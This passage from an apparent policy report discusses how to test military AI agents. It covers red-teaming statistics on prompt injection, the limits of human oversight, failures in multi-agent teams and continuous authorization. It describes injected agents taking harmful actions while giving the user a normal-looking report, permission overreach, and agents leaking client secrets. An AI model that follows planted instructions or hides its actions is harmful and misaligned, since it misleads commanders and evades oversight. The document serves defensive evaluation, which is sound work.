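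Deceptive sensor reports may contain no instructions, so a filter that searches for hostile instructions would not catch them. If an enemy makes a destroyed bridge look intact, the agent can reason correctly and still send a convoy to the wrong place. Armies have long deceived human staffs in similar ways, so a fair test would subject staffs with and without the agent to the same deception. The agent might check more sources than a tired officer would, or it might accept a forgery that would make the officer suspicious.

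An attacker can also misuse permissions that an agent legitimately holds, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a purchasing agent whose owner grants it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

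Established cyber tests can examine some of this. Testers can check passwords, network boundaries and database permissions in a cooperative assessment, and can use forged documents in an adversarial one. But a red team skilled at breaking into servers may not know how to mislead a language model. Even a team that knows how may need more than two weeks to learn how a particular agent responds.

### How often attackers succeed

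CAISI's January 2025 tests used an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted such attacks. The agent worked in simulated versions of an office, a travel service, a messaging system and a bank. In each, it encountered hostile data while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

Red teamers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks and holding back others for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on the held-back tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A program office that tried only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

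CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five hostile tasks from 57 percent on the first attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attempt had been independent, with a 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80 percent result is consistent with tasks that varied widely in difficulty, because repetition adds little where an attack hardly ever works.

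The average also hid differences in harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom, and this attack succeeded less often but would do far more damage. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task. A test of the force-allocation agent should likewise report leaked convoy schedules separately from misspelled place names.

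A much larger contest followed in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside data worked far more often than attacks typed directly to the agent:

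| What the attacker made the agent do | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These percentages measure successes per user session. Dividing the 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives only about 3.4 percent, so a test report has to state what counts as one attack.

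The organizers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one query per target behavior, attackers succeeded on 20 to 60 percent of the behaviors, depending on the model. With ten queries per behavior, they succeeded on nearly all of the behaviors against most models. Because the organizers chose attacks that had already worked, these rates show what an enemy with a good collection of attacks could do, rather than what an average attacker would achieve.

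Defenses can also look better than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed to get around each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The study combined automated attacks with a human contest on ten models and five defenses. In the contest, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user would have had less reason to be suspicious.

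Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, required attacks in most of their 41 scenarios to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. A program checked most of the actions, and an AI judge usually scored the message. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read, left it out of its summary, and gave the user an otherwise normal report.

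The contest drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The choice of model therefore matters, but Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. CAISI reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks developed against more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, while the reverse was much less common. Testers should therefore collect attacks that have succeeded against the most resistant models available, even if the headquarters uses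 a less resistant one.

The contest made the attackers' work easier in some ways. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, but that seems too strong. The prize pool was $40,000, and a hostile state could spend far more. The organizers also removed duplicate attacks from the count, while an enemy can repeat an attack that works.

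Newer models have since replaced these 13, so these rates should not go into a test report for an agent fielded today. The organizers have repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the company behind Beam, is also helping to sponsor a three-week public contest against agents in the form customers use. Its results should be a better guide to fielded agents than attacks on a simulated conversation.

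### The Pentagon's red teams for AI

The Pentagon's ability to run such tests on its own agents is at an early stage. DOT&E's summary of the Cyber Assessment Program lists 72 activities in fiscal 2025, including one AI assessment. In October 2024 the program took part in a Navy event that paired AI-enabled attackers with AI-enabled defenders. It also hosted three working groups to review the methods and tools that counter-AI red teams need. Several organizations, including the Pentagon's AI office and the Pacific command, want help with assessments in fiscal 2026.

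One event in 72 may understate the effort, because classified programs and other offices also run tests. The effort still looks small compared with the number of agents the department's staff have built.

In 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others. The team is meant to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in operational exercises, using physical deception, electronic warfare and cyberattacks as well as attacks on the AI itself. Combining these methods is realistic because an enemy could jam a drone's radio and show its camera a decoy at the same time.

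SABER should help most with systems that perceive through sensors. The force-allocation agent mainly reads text and databases, so its testers would need different skills and a different test range. They could still, like SABER, keep a specialist team that collects attacks and tries them on many systems. A program office that hires a new red team for each agent would lose much of what the team learned when its contract ends.

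### What the security agencies advise

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US civilian networks, released the joint guidance on agents on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). Its co-authors included the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

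Defense Secretary Hegseth had already made Agent Network a priority in a January 2026 memorandum, and the Pentagon launched it in June, after the agencies gave that advice. A system that gives commanders options for battle is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive. The guidance is not binding, and a military commander may have good reason to accept risks that a company would not. But the Pentagon has not publicly explained what evidence would justify going beyond advice that one of its own agencies helped write.

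The agencies also describe faults that testers can look for. An agent may check a user's permissions when it starts and never check again. Several agents may share one password, or trust one another so completely that an attacker who controls one can direct the rest. These are ordinary security faults, and a cooperative assessment should find many of them.

The guidance also calls for evaluations designed specifically for agents. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, notes that it emphasizes red-teaming throughout a system's life. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice on agents for cyber defense. Its recommendations, as listed in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, include regular red-teaming and giving agents more autonomy only as the evidence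 for them improves. A program office could adopt that advice and still not know how many attacks to try or what result would be good enough.

### What test plans still lack

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much effort they can put in. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon has specialists who supply this information. DOT&E reports that its threat intelligence unit helped a hypersonic missile program's planners evaluate the missile against cyber and physical threats.

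The force-allocation agent's testers need to know whether an enemy has access to the same model, which status reports it could forge, and whether it can see the agent's proposals. They also need to estimate how capable the enemy's own AI is, because capable models could generate and revise attacks around the clock without a large team of human experts. No public Pentagon threat model covers these questions for AI agents. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E called for significant and sustained investment in test facilities, partly to imitate threats that use AI.

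Test plans also need an attack budget, which sets how many attempts the red team may make, how long it has, and what help it gets. Suppose five testers each make 50 attempts a day for ten days, or 2,500 in all, while an enemy can make 50,000. The table shows each side's chance of finding at least one working attack, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | Red team, 2,500 attempts | Enemy, 50,000 attempts |
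|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 39% |

In the middle row, the red team would probably find no successful attack on an agent that the enemy would almost certainly hijack. Automated attacks can add many more attempts with little effort. Skill also matters. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a small number of skilled participants contributed a large share of the results, so five inexperienced attackers and five experts could use the same budget and reach opposite conclusions.

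A rule for stopping the test is just as important. If the red team stops at its first success, the headquarters learns that an attacker can hijack the agent, but not how reliably or whether a worse attack exists. Stopping when new discoveries become rare would not have worked in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, because the number of successful attacks on every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

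A better rule would fix the budget in advance and require the team to use all of it. After each success, the team would try to make the attack more reliable and more damaging, then look for a different one. The report would give the number of attackers, their experience, what they knew about the defense, and how many attempts they made. An official could then judge whether a real enemy would try harder.

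The AI manual requires testers to attack the systems it covers, but it sets no attack budget or stopping rule, and it uses the term "counter-AI techniques" without defining it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, finds that each military service decides for itself which adversarial scenarios are necessary. A result that satisfies the Air Force may therefore not satisfy the Navy. The paper recommends making adversarial security testing part of operational testing.

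In Section 1512 of the 2026 defense authorization act, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write an AI security policy that addresses prompt injection, among other threats. Naming the threat is useful, but testers also need to know how hard to attack a system.

Testers also need a rule for repeating attacks when defenses change. Rerunning every attack that has worked before is quick and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but people or software must search again to find weaknesses in the new defense. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time, while a new search found an attack that succeeded 81 percent of the time, so rerunning only old attacks can understate the risk.

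A full search for attacks after every change would take a lot of time. If the Pentagon replaces a model every month, a two-week adversarial assessment would take up about half of each model's time in service, not counting reconnaissance. Testers could rerun old attacks after every change and reserve new searches for a new model, a new tool or a redesigned defense. Attacks the vendor has seen are more useful for repairing a model than for testing it, because engineers can train the model to resist those examples without making it much harder to attack in other ways. Testers should therefore keep some attacks secret from the vendor.

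### Containing an attack that succeeds

The Pentagon arguably does not need an agent that is impossible to hijack. Banks assume that some employees will fall for fraudulent emails, so they limit what each employee can do. Similarly, an agent with few permissions, on a network with strong internal barriers, may do little harm even if it follows an enemy's instructions.

This argument is strong in the case of the force-allocation agent. A hijacked agent with a read-only account cannot delete a reservation, and the program that checks its proposals still blocks any that use reserved companies. If the agent has no way to send messages outside the headquarters, it cannot email a convoy schedule to the enemy.

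Containment is also easier to test than resistance to hijacking. Testers can assume the attack has worked, replace the model with a program that deliberately makes the most harmful tool calls available, and try every database, tool and outgoing connection the agent can reach. The result does not depend on how cleverly someone phrases a hostile document, and it remains useful when the vendor changes the model, provided the permissions and surrounding software stay the same.

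But a hijacked agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The agent that hid the email about a deadline used only functions it was supposed to have. In the case of the force-allocation agent, permissions protect the databases much better than the quality of the advice. The agent could recommend a slow transport company and leave a faster one off the list. That proposal would break no rule, and the commander might have no reason to question it.

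Isolation also makes some agents less useful. The force-allocation agent can do its job with three databases and one screen, but an agent that combines intelligence from many sources loses much of its value if it can't read them. Wider access gives an enemy more places to plant instructions and lets a hijacked agent collect more secrets. Testers can still verify limits on what such an agent sends and changes, but they would have to rely more heavily on its resistance to hijacking.

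## Testing operators and teams of agents as one system

If a hijacked force-allocation agent recommends a slow transport company without breaking any rule, only the officer who reads the proposal can stop it. Operational testers therefore have to evaluate the agent and its users together, as the law's reference to "typical military users" implies.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people do. People can also overrule the machine when it is right. A system with 95 percent reliable AI can therefore be less reliable in use than one with 90 percent reliable AI, if its errors are harder for people to correct.

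For example, suppose officers wrongly reject 2 percent of good proposals from either of two agents. They catch and correct 10 percent of the first agent's errors, which are hard to see, and 70 percent of the second agent's:

First agent: 95% × 98% + 5% × 10% = 93.6 percent correct decisions

Second agent: 90% × 98% + 10% × 70% = 95.2 percent correct decisions

A program office that tested only the software would buy the first agent and get worse decisions.

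### What a human in the loop needs

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The person then has authority to intervene, but effective supervision also requires an accurate understanding of the system, enough time and a manageable workload. An officer supervising the force-allocation agent has to know, for instance, that the agent sometimes relies on old notes when the maintenance database is slow. The officer also needs time to check the note behind a proposal before the trucks leave, and few enough other proposals to notice that this one needs checking.

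The time available depends on how fast proposals arrive. Suppose an officer works an eight-hour shift and can spend half of it, or 14,400 seconds, on proposals. The two tempos here are invented:

Quiet day, 10 proposals: 14,400 ÷ 10 = 1,440 seconds each, or 24 minutes

Heavy fighting, 480 proposals: 14,400 ÷ 480 = 30 seconds each

If an officer takes 45 seconds to read a proposal and 15 minutes to judge it, the officer can easily keep up on the quiet day. In heavy fighting, the officer can't read all 480 proposals and can properly judge only 16, about 3 percent. The headquarters would need 30 officers to judge them all.

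An agent could plausibly make one proposal a minute if it doesn't wait for requests. In the force-allocation scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, the system's output determines the officer's workload regardless of staff size, and the officer has the least time to intervene when the tempo is highest.

Testers should run the headquarters at the fastest tempo it expects and check what happens to the proposals nobody has read. Proposals left in a queue will go out of date. If the officer clicks "approve" on all of them instead, the log will record 480 human decisions, although the agent made nearly all of them. Designers could slow the agent down or combine related proposals. They could also use fixed rules to pick out the moves that need a full review, but one officer could still handle only 16 of those per shift.

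### How well people catch an agent's errors

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when the available evidence should make a person question it. In the older research that Richard and colleagues review, more automation usually improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people recovered less well when the automation failed. As a system proves reliable, its operators pay less attention to it.

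Recent studies of AI agents suggest that people can also miss errors even when they work hard to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. How often they found defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. An officer could spend 24 minutes checking road distances when the problem is an outdated truck count.

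Better displays may not help people supervise agents more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When participants were shown a standard list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A program office that tested such an interface by asking officers whether they liked it could easily mistake the added confidence for better supervision.

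Asking for permission at each risky step has limits too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40 percent (96 of 238) of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts. In the study's initial sample, participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, through their rules and decisions combined, than the human-in-the-loop group did, although only 16 of the 94 participants were in the rule-writing group. Engineers should therefore test the rules a headquarters writes for its agent as carefully as the agent itself.

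None of these studies used military staff, and Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Trained officers who are accountable for a convoy may be more careful than study participants, but war adds fatigue and time pressure, so nobody should assume officers will do better until testers have measured it.

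*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents while they run. Watching the force-allocation agent run would help an officer notice a skipped database query before the agent built a plan on old notes. But watching a run takes longer than reading its result, so at 30 seconds per proposal only software could watch every run.

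### Measuring supervision

The easiest measure of supervision to collect is the approval rate, but it is ambiguous. Approvals rise when an agent gets better, and they also rise when officers stop reading. Two invented headquarters show the problem:

| | First headquarters | Second headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Bad proposals | 3 | 20 |
| Bad proposals the officers reject | 3 | 3 |
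| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad proposals the officers approve | 0 | 17 |

Testers can tell the two headquarters apart by planting errors, such as a proposal that uses a company with no fuel, and counting how many the officers catch. In this example, the first headquarters should catch nearly all of them and the second about 15 percent. Testers also need to count the good proposals that officers reject, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

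The planted errors should be rare. If every third proposal is wrong, officers will soon become more suspicious than they would be in service. But rare errors provide little data, and Helmer and colleagues warn that testers can get at best tens of participants for most systems. Suppose 20 officers each see 200 proposals with 10 planted errors, and together they catch 120 of the 200 errors. Some officers are more careful than others, so the results are not independent. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between one officer's results:

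Effective sample = 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71

95 percent confidence interval ≈ 60% ± 11 points

That is precise enough to show that the officers miss many errors, but not to detect a small improvement from a new screen.

Testers can also ask officers how sure they are of each decision and compare the answers with the results. They can switch the agent off mid-shift and time how long the staff takes to produce a sound plan without it. They can measure how much human review an agent needs to reach a set standard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. At 480 proposals a shift, that difference would mean about 46 more reviews, or nearly 12 hours of an officer's time.

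### Why good agents can make a bad team

Suppose the headquarters replaces its single agent with a team in which an orchestrator divides each request among subagents for transport, fuel, maintenance and routes, then combines their answers. Small error rates add up across subagents as they do across steps. If four subagents each have an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all four will be right about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). This figure does not account for interactions between the agents.

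Subagents can produce plans that are each valid but conflict with one another. The route subagent might send the convoy across a bridge at 2 a.m. to avoid air attack, while the fuel subagent schedules tankers at the near bank for 6 a.m. Testers who examined each subagent separately would pass both, but together the plans leave the convoy without fuel.

Errors can also seem more certain as agents relay them. The maintenance subagent reads that six trucks "may" be ready on Thursday and tells the transport subagent to expect them then. The transport subagent includes them in the 20 trucks it reports for Thursday, and the officer can't tell from the report that six are in doubt.

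In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) searched more than 2,500 runs for checks that might stop such errors. The agents in these runs worked for different people or organizations and held private information. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after accepting text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the four sources. An enemy could exploit the same trust by sending hostile messages through one compromised agent.

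Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and don't estimate how often failures occur. Subagents in one headquarters also share a commander and could share data, which should make checking easier. But that doesn't help if no agent checks, so designers should build the check into the software.

Testers also lack a specification for the messages between agents. In conventional software, engineers might define a field for working trucks that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 20, so testers know which values to try. The maintenance subagent instead writes a sentence when it runs, which the transport subagent interprets. Designers could restore part of the specification by requiring a number, a source and a time for each truck count. Some military judgments won't fit fixed fields, however.

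In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely analyzed 150 recorded runs with expert annotators and developed a taxonomy of 14 kinds of team failure in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the task. Annotators applied the labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.88, and the dataset includes more than 1,600 labeled runs from seven popular agent-team frameworks. The taxonomy gives testers a list of failures to look for, but the runs are not a sample of military work, so they can't show which failures would be most common in a headquarters.

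### When no agent takes responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A team had a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

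The test was meant to show which of the two goals the agents would favor, since they couldn't meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445.

Teams generally caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A program office therefore can't predict a team's behavior from a test of the single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

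Much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting statistically for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. The behaviors explained less of the gap on the news task. An AI model labeled the behaviors after learning each run's outcome, which could have biased the labels.

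Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The most dependable fix combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a lead agent that was responsible for meeting it and could change any part of the software. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a similar fix on ten consulting tasks, and it worked well for the model that had a clear gap.

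The study tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. For the force-allocation team, the fix would be to make one subagent responsible for checking that the combined plan works, and to let it change the bridge crossing or the fuel delivery. Testers should then use the logs to confirm whether the subagent does this.

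### Separate agents that want the same trucks

A theater headquarters might instead let each brigade have its own agent, all drawing on the same 12 transport companies. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this kind of competition in 77 scenarios. They compared one coordinating agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate:

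| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where agents shared a group order or booking, a coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. Agents almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in many runs the message arrived after that agent had placed it.

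Which fix worked depended on the setting. A lead agent helped divide the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order worked about as well as rerunning the failed cases. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent in a plain rerun. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's success rate to 95 percent, above the coordinator's rate.

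A headquarters could similarly block a truck assignment until the agent has read every brigade's messages, but it would have to test this fix in its own setting. A single coordinator may be the simpler choice within one command but would be harder to arrange in a coalition, where each country controls its own data.

Agents can also get in one another's way without exchanging messages. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and added a warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but did not all settle on one road. Convoys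 planned by copies of one model could crowd a road in the same way, which a test with only one convoy would not show.

### Planting faults between agents

Testers can use fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors, on the messages between agents as well as on a single agent's tools. For the force-allocation team, they could take a successful run, change the maintenance subagent's message from "14 of 20 trucks work" to "20 of 20 trucks work", and rerun everything after that point.

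Suppose they do this 100 times. The transport subagent catches the error in 10 runs, the orchestrator in 25 and the officer in 15, so in the other 50 runs the headquarters orders trucks that don't work. The officer sees 65 bad plans and stops only 23 percent of them. Engineers might add an automatic comparison with the maintenance database at the first handoff, then repeat the test.

Richard and colleagues suggest using the 14 failures in the taxonomy as a checklist for such tests. Testers could alter messages from successful runs to imitate each failure, or replay failures from earlier trials. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent teams, describes a system called AEGIS that turns categories of failure into errors to inject deliberately.

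Testers know the cause of a fault they planted, which is often hard to establish for a fault that occurs naturally. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for evaluating agent teams, found that failed runs often ended with a plausible but unusable answer and no error message. AI judges sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong, even when they had access to the correct answer.

Fault injection shows how a team handles the faults that testers plant, but it doesn't measure how often those faults occur naturally. It can also miss failures that nobody has imagined. For example, Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 kinds of failure between agents working for different people. Some of these, such as leaking a client's secrets, would rarely arise in a team with one client.

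### Running the whole team

Only a test of the whole team can show how often the finished plans are good. But testers may not know which agent caused a bad plan, and an agent can behave badly even when the plan is good. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, two agents agreed to a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, although one had revealed confidential information about its client. Testers should therefore score each agent's conduct as well as the team's result.

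The result also applies only to the team tested. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interactions between agents can make existing failures more or less likely and can create new ones. If the headquarters adds an air-transport subagent, testing it alone won't show whether the other agents will work well with it.

Trials with officers are expensive, but testers can first run the agents thousands of times without people and collect the bad plans they produce. They can then mix those plans with good ones and show them to officers at realistic speeds. Suppose 6 percent of the team's proposals are bad, and officers miss 10 percent of the bad ones on a quiet day and 60 percent in heavy fighting:

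Quiet day: 10 proposals × 6% × 10% = 0.06 bad approvals a shift, or one every 17 shifts

Heavy fighting: 480 proposals × 6% × 60% ≈ 17 bad approvals a shift

The software is equally reliable in both cases. A test at the quiet tempo would make the headquarters look safe, even though that headquarters would approve a bad plan about every half hour in heavy fighting.

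## Continuous authorization: what it approves

An authorization to operate (ATO) covers security risk, not the quality of plans, so a headquarters that regularly approves bad plans can still have a valid ATO. Continuous authorization (cATO) lets a team change an authorized system faster, but the authorizing official still judges security.

### How an ordinary authorization works

Federal agencies authorize systems through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology developed to help them comply with information security law. Pentagon Instruction 8510.01, listed by CDAO, applies the RMF to defense systems. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows a fictional drone program through the process. The force-allocation agent would go through the same steps.

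The program office first has to find an authorizing official, a senior leader who can accept the risk for this kind of system, and learn what evidence that official expects. There is no single directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, and their paperwork differs.

The office then categorizes the agent by the sensitivity of its information. Convoy schedules are sensitive because an enemy who reads one knows where to set an ambush. The category determines which security requirements, called controls, the office must select. The catalog has more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems need several hundred. One control might require the headquarters to close the accounts of officers who leave, and another might require it to record every login.

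Engineers put the controls in place and document them. If the agent runs on a platform that officials have already authorized, the platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the controls. That would leave fewer than 80 of 400 controls for the agent's own engineers.

Next, an assessor checks the controls. In Carroll's example, the assessor spends one or two weeks reading documents, interviewing staff and inspecting the configuration. Real assessments range from a phone call to a physical audit.

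The authorizing official reads the findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For instance, the official might accept a minor flaw in the agent's server because nobody outside the headquarters can reach the server. A contractor can do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. Once the official does, the authorization to operate (ATO) lasts up to three years.

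The last step is to monitor the controls for as long as the system runs. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll finds that programs rarely achieve it. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so officials tend to look at a system again when its ATO expires.

Programs may also have to submit "significant" changes for review, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. A manager with an urgent fix can release it and risk an objection, or hold it for months while the official's staff work through their queue.

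### What continuous authorization adds

In 2018, the Air Force software unit Kessel Run obtained approval for its pipeline, the series of automated steps that builds, checks and releases software. Its developers could then release each validated update without a new authorization. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a department-wide memorandum, set three conditions for working this way.

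The first condition is continuous monitoring. A team has to feed its security controls into a dashboard that shows the authorizing official the state of the system in near real time. The second is active cyber defense, which means responding to attacks as they happen in addition to scanning for flaws and patching them. The third is a secure software supply chain, which makes it harder to slip hostile code into a component before it reaches the headquarters. To meet this condition, the team has to use an approved platform and pipeline.

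The authorizing official proposes a system for cATO, and the Pentagon's chief information security officer (CISO) decides whether to grant it. A cATO has no expiry date, but the CISO can revoke it, for example after an incident caused by poor security practice. The original ATO stays in force, so a team that loses its cATO can go back to the slower process.

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists the detailed requirements. In DevSecOps, development, security and operations staff share one process. An applicant needs a current ATO with no findings rated high or very high, so cATO can't shorten a program's first authorization. Outside specialists must try to break into the system within 90 days and every year after that.

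Assessors also examine the team's training and procedures and ask for evidence that its control gates work. Control gates are automated checkpoints that stop a release when a scan finds a problem beyond an agreed limit.

The Pentagon's implementation guide for cATO covers the same three competencies, according to ExecutiveGov. It responds to a complaint from many defense agencies, reported by MeriTalk, that obtaining an ATO is the longest step in developing and deploying software.

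### One patch, from flaw to fix

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in an open-source library that the force-allocation agent uses to read status reports. An attacker could crash the agent by sending it a malformed report. Under a cATO, the team might fix the flaw in, say, a day.

At 9 a.m., the team searches its software bill of materials, a list of the components in each product, and finds the library in the agent's control loop. By 10, a developer has switched to the corrected version. If an AI tool made the change and the change affects a security-critical function, the rules described in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) require a person to review and approve it.

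The pipeline then builds the new version and lists its components. One scanner checks the code for known kinds of error, and another attacks the running program. The team allows no critical findings, but the first build has one because the corrected library brought in an outdated component, so the gate blocks it. The developer replaces the component, the second build passes, and at 2 p.m. the pipeline installs it at the headquarters without a new signature. Security staff watch the dashboard for unusual behavior and can restore the old version.

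This works only inside the cATO's boundary. If a Navy software factory builds the agent but a ship runs it, the ship has its own ATO, and the two organizations need an agreement before updates can pass between them.

### What the officials have signed

The authorizing official who signs the ATO accepts the cybersecurity risk of running a particular system for a particular mission within a defined boundary. When the CISO approves the cATO, they accept that the team can keep that risk within agreed limits while it changes the software. Neither official certifies that the agent makes good proposals.

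The mission affects the authorization decision. Carroll explains that the framework evaluates people, processes and technology together, so the same software needs a separate ATO when a different unit uses it for a different job. The Department of Defense criteria also call for teams to measure the mission consequences of security events. An authorizing official might therefore ask how badly a leaked convoy schedule would hurt the river crossing, but does not have to ask whether the schedule was a good one.

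The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the process to AI systems, but it too deals with cybersecurity risk.

A newer rule comes closer to covering mission performance. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since September 8, 2026, requires each part of the department to set measurable performance benchmarks for its AI-enabled capabilities, verify them before deployment, and keep monitoring them in operation. A headquarters could, for example, track how many of the agent's proposals officers find acceptable. But the organization that fields the agent sets and verifies its own benchmarks, and the instruction sets no minimum score, so a valid cATO is poor evidence that the agent has met a demanding benchmark.

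### A patch, a new tool and a permitted mistake

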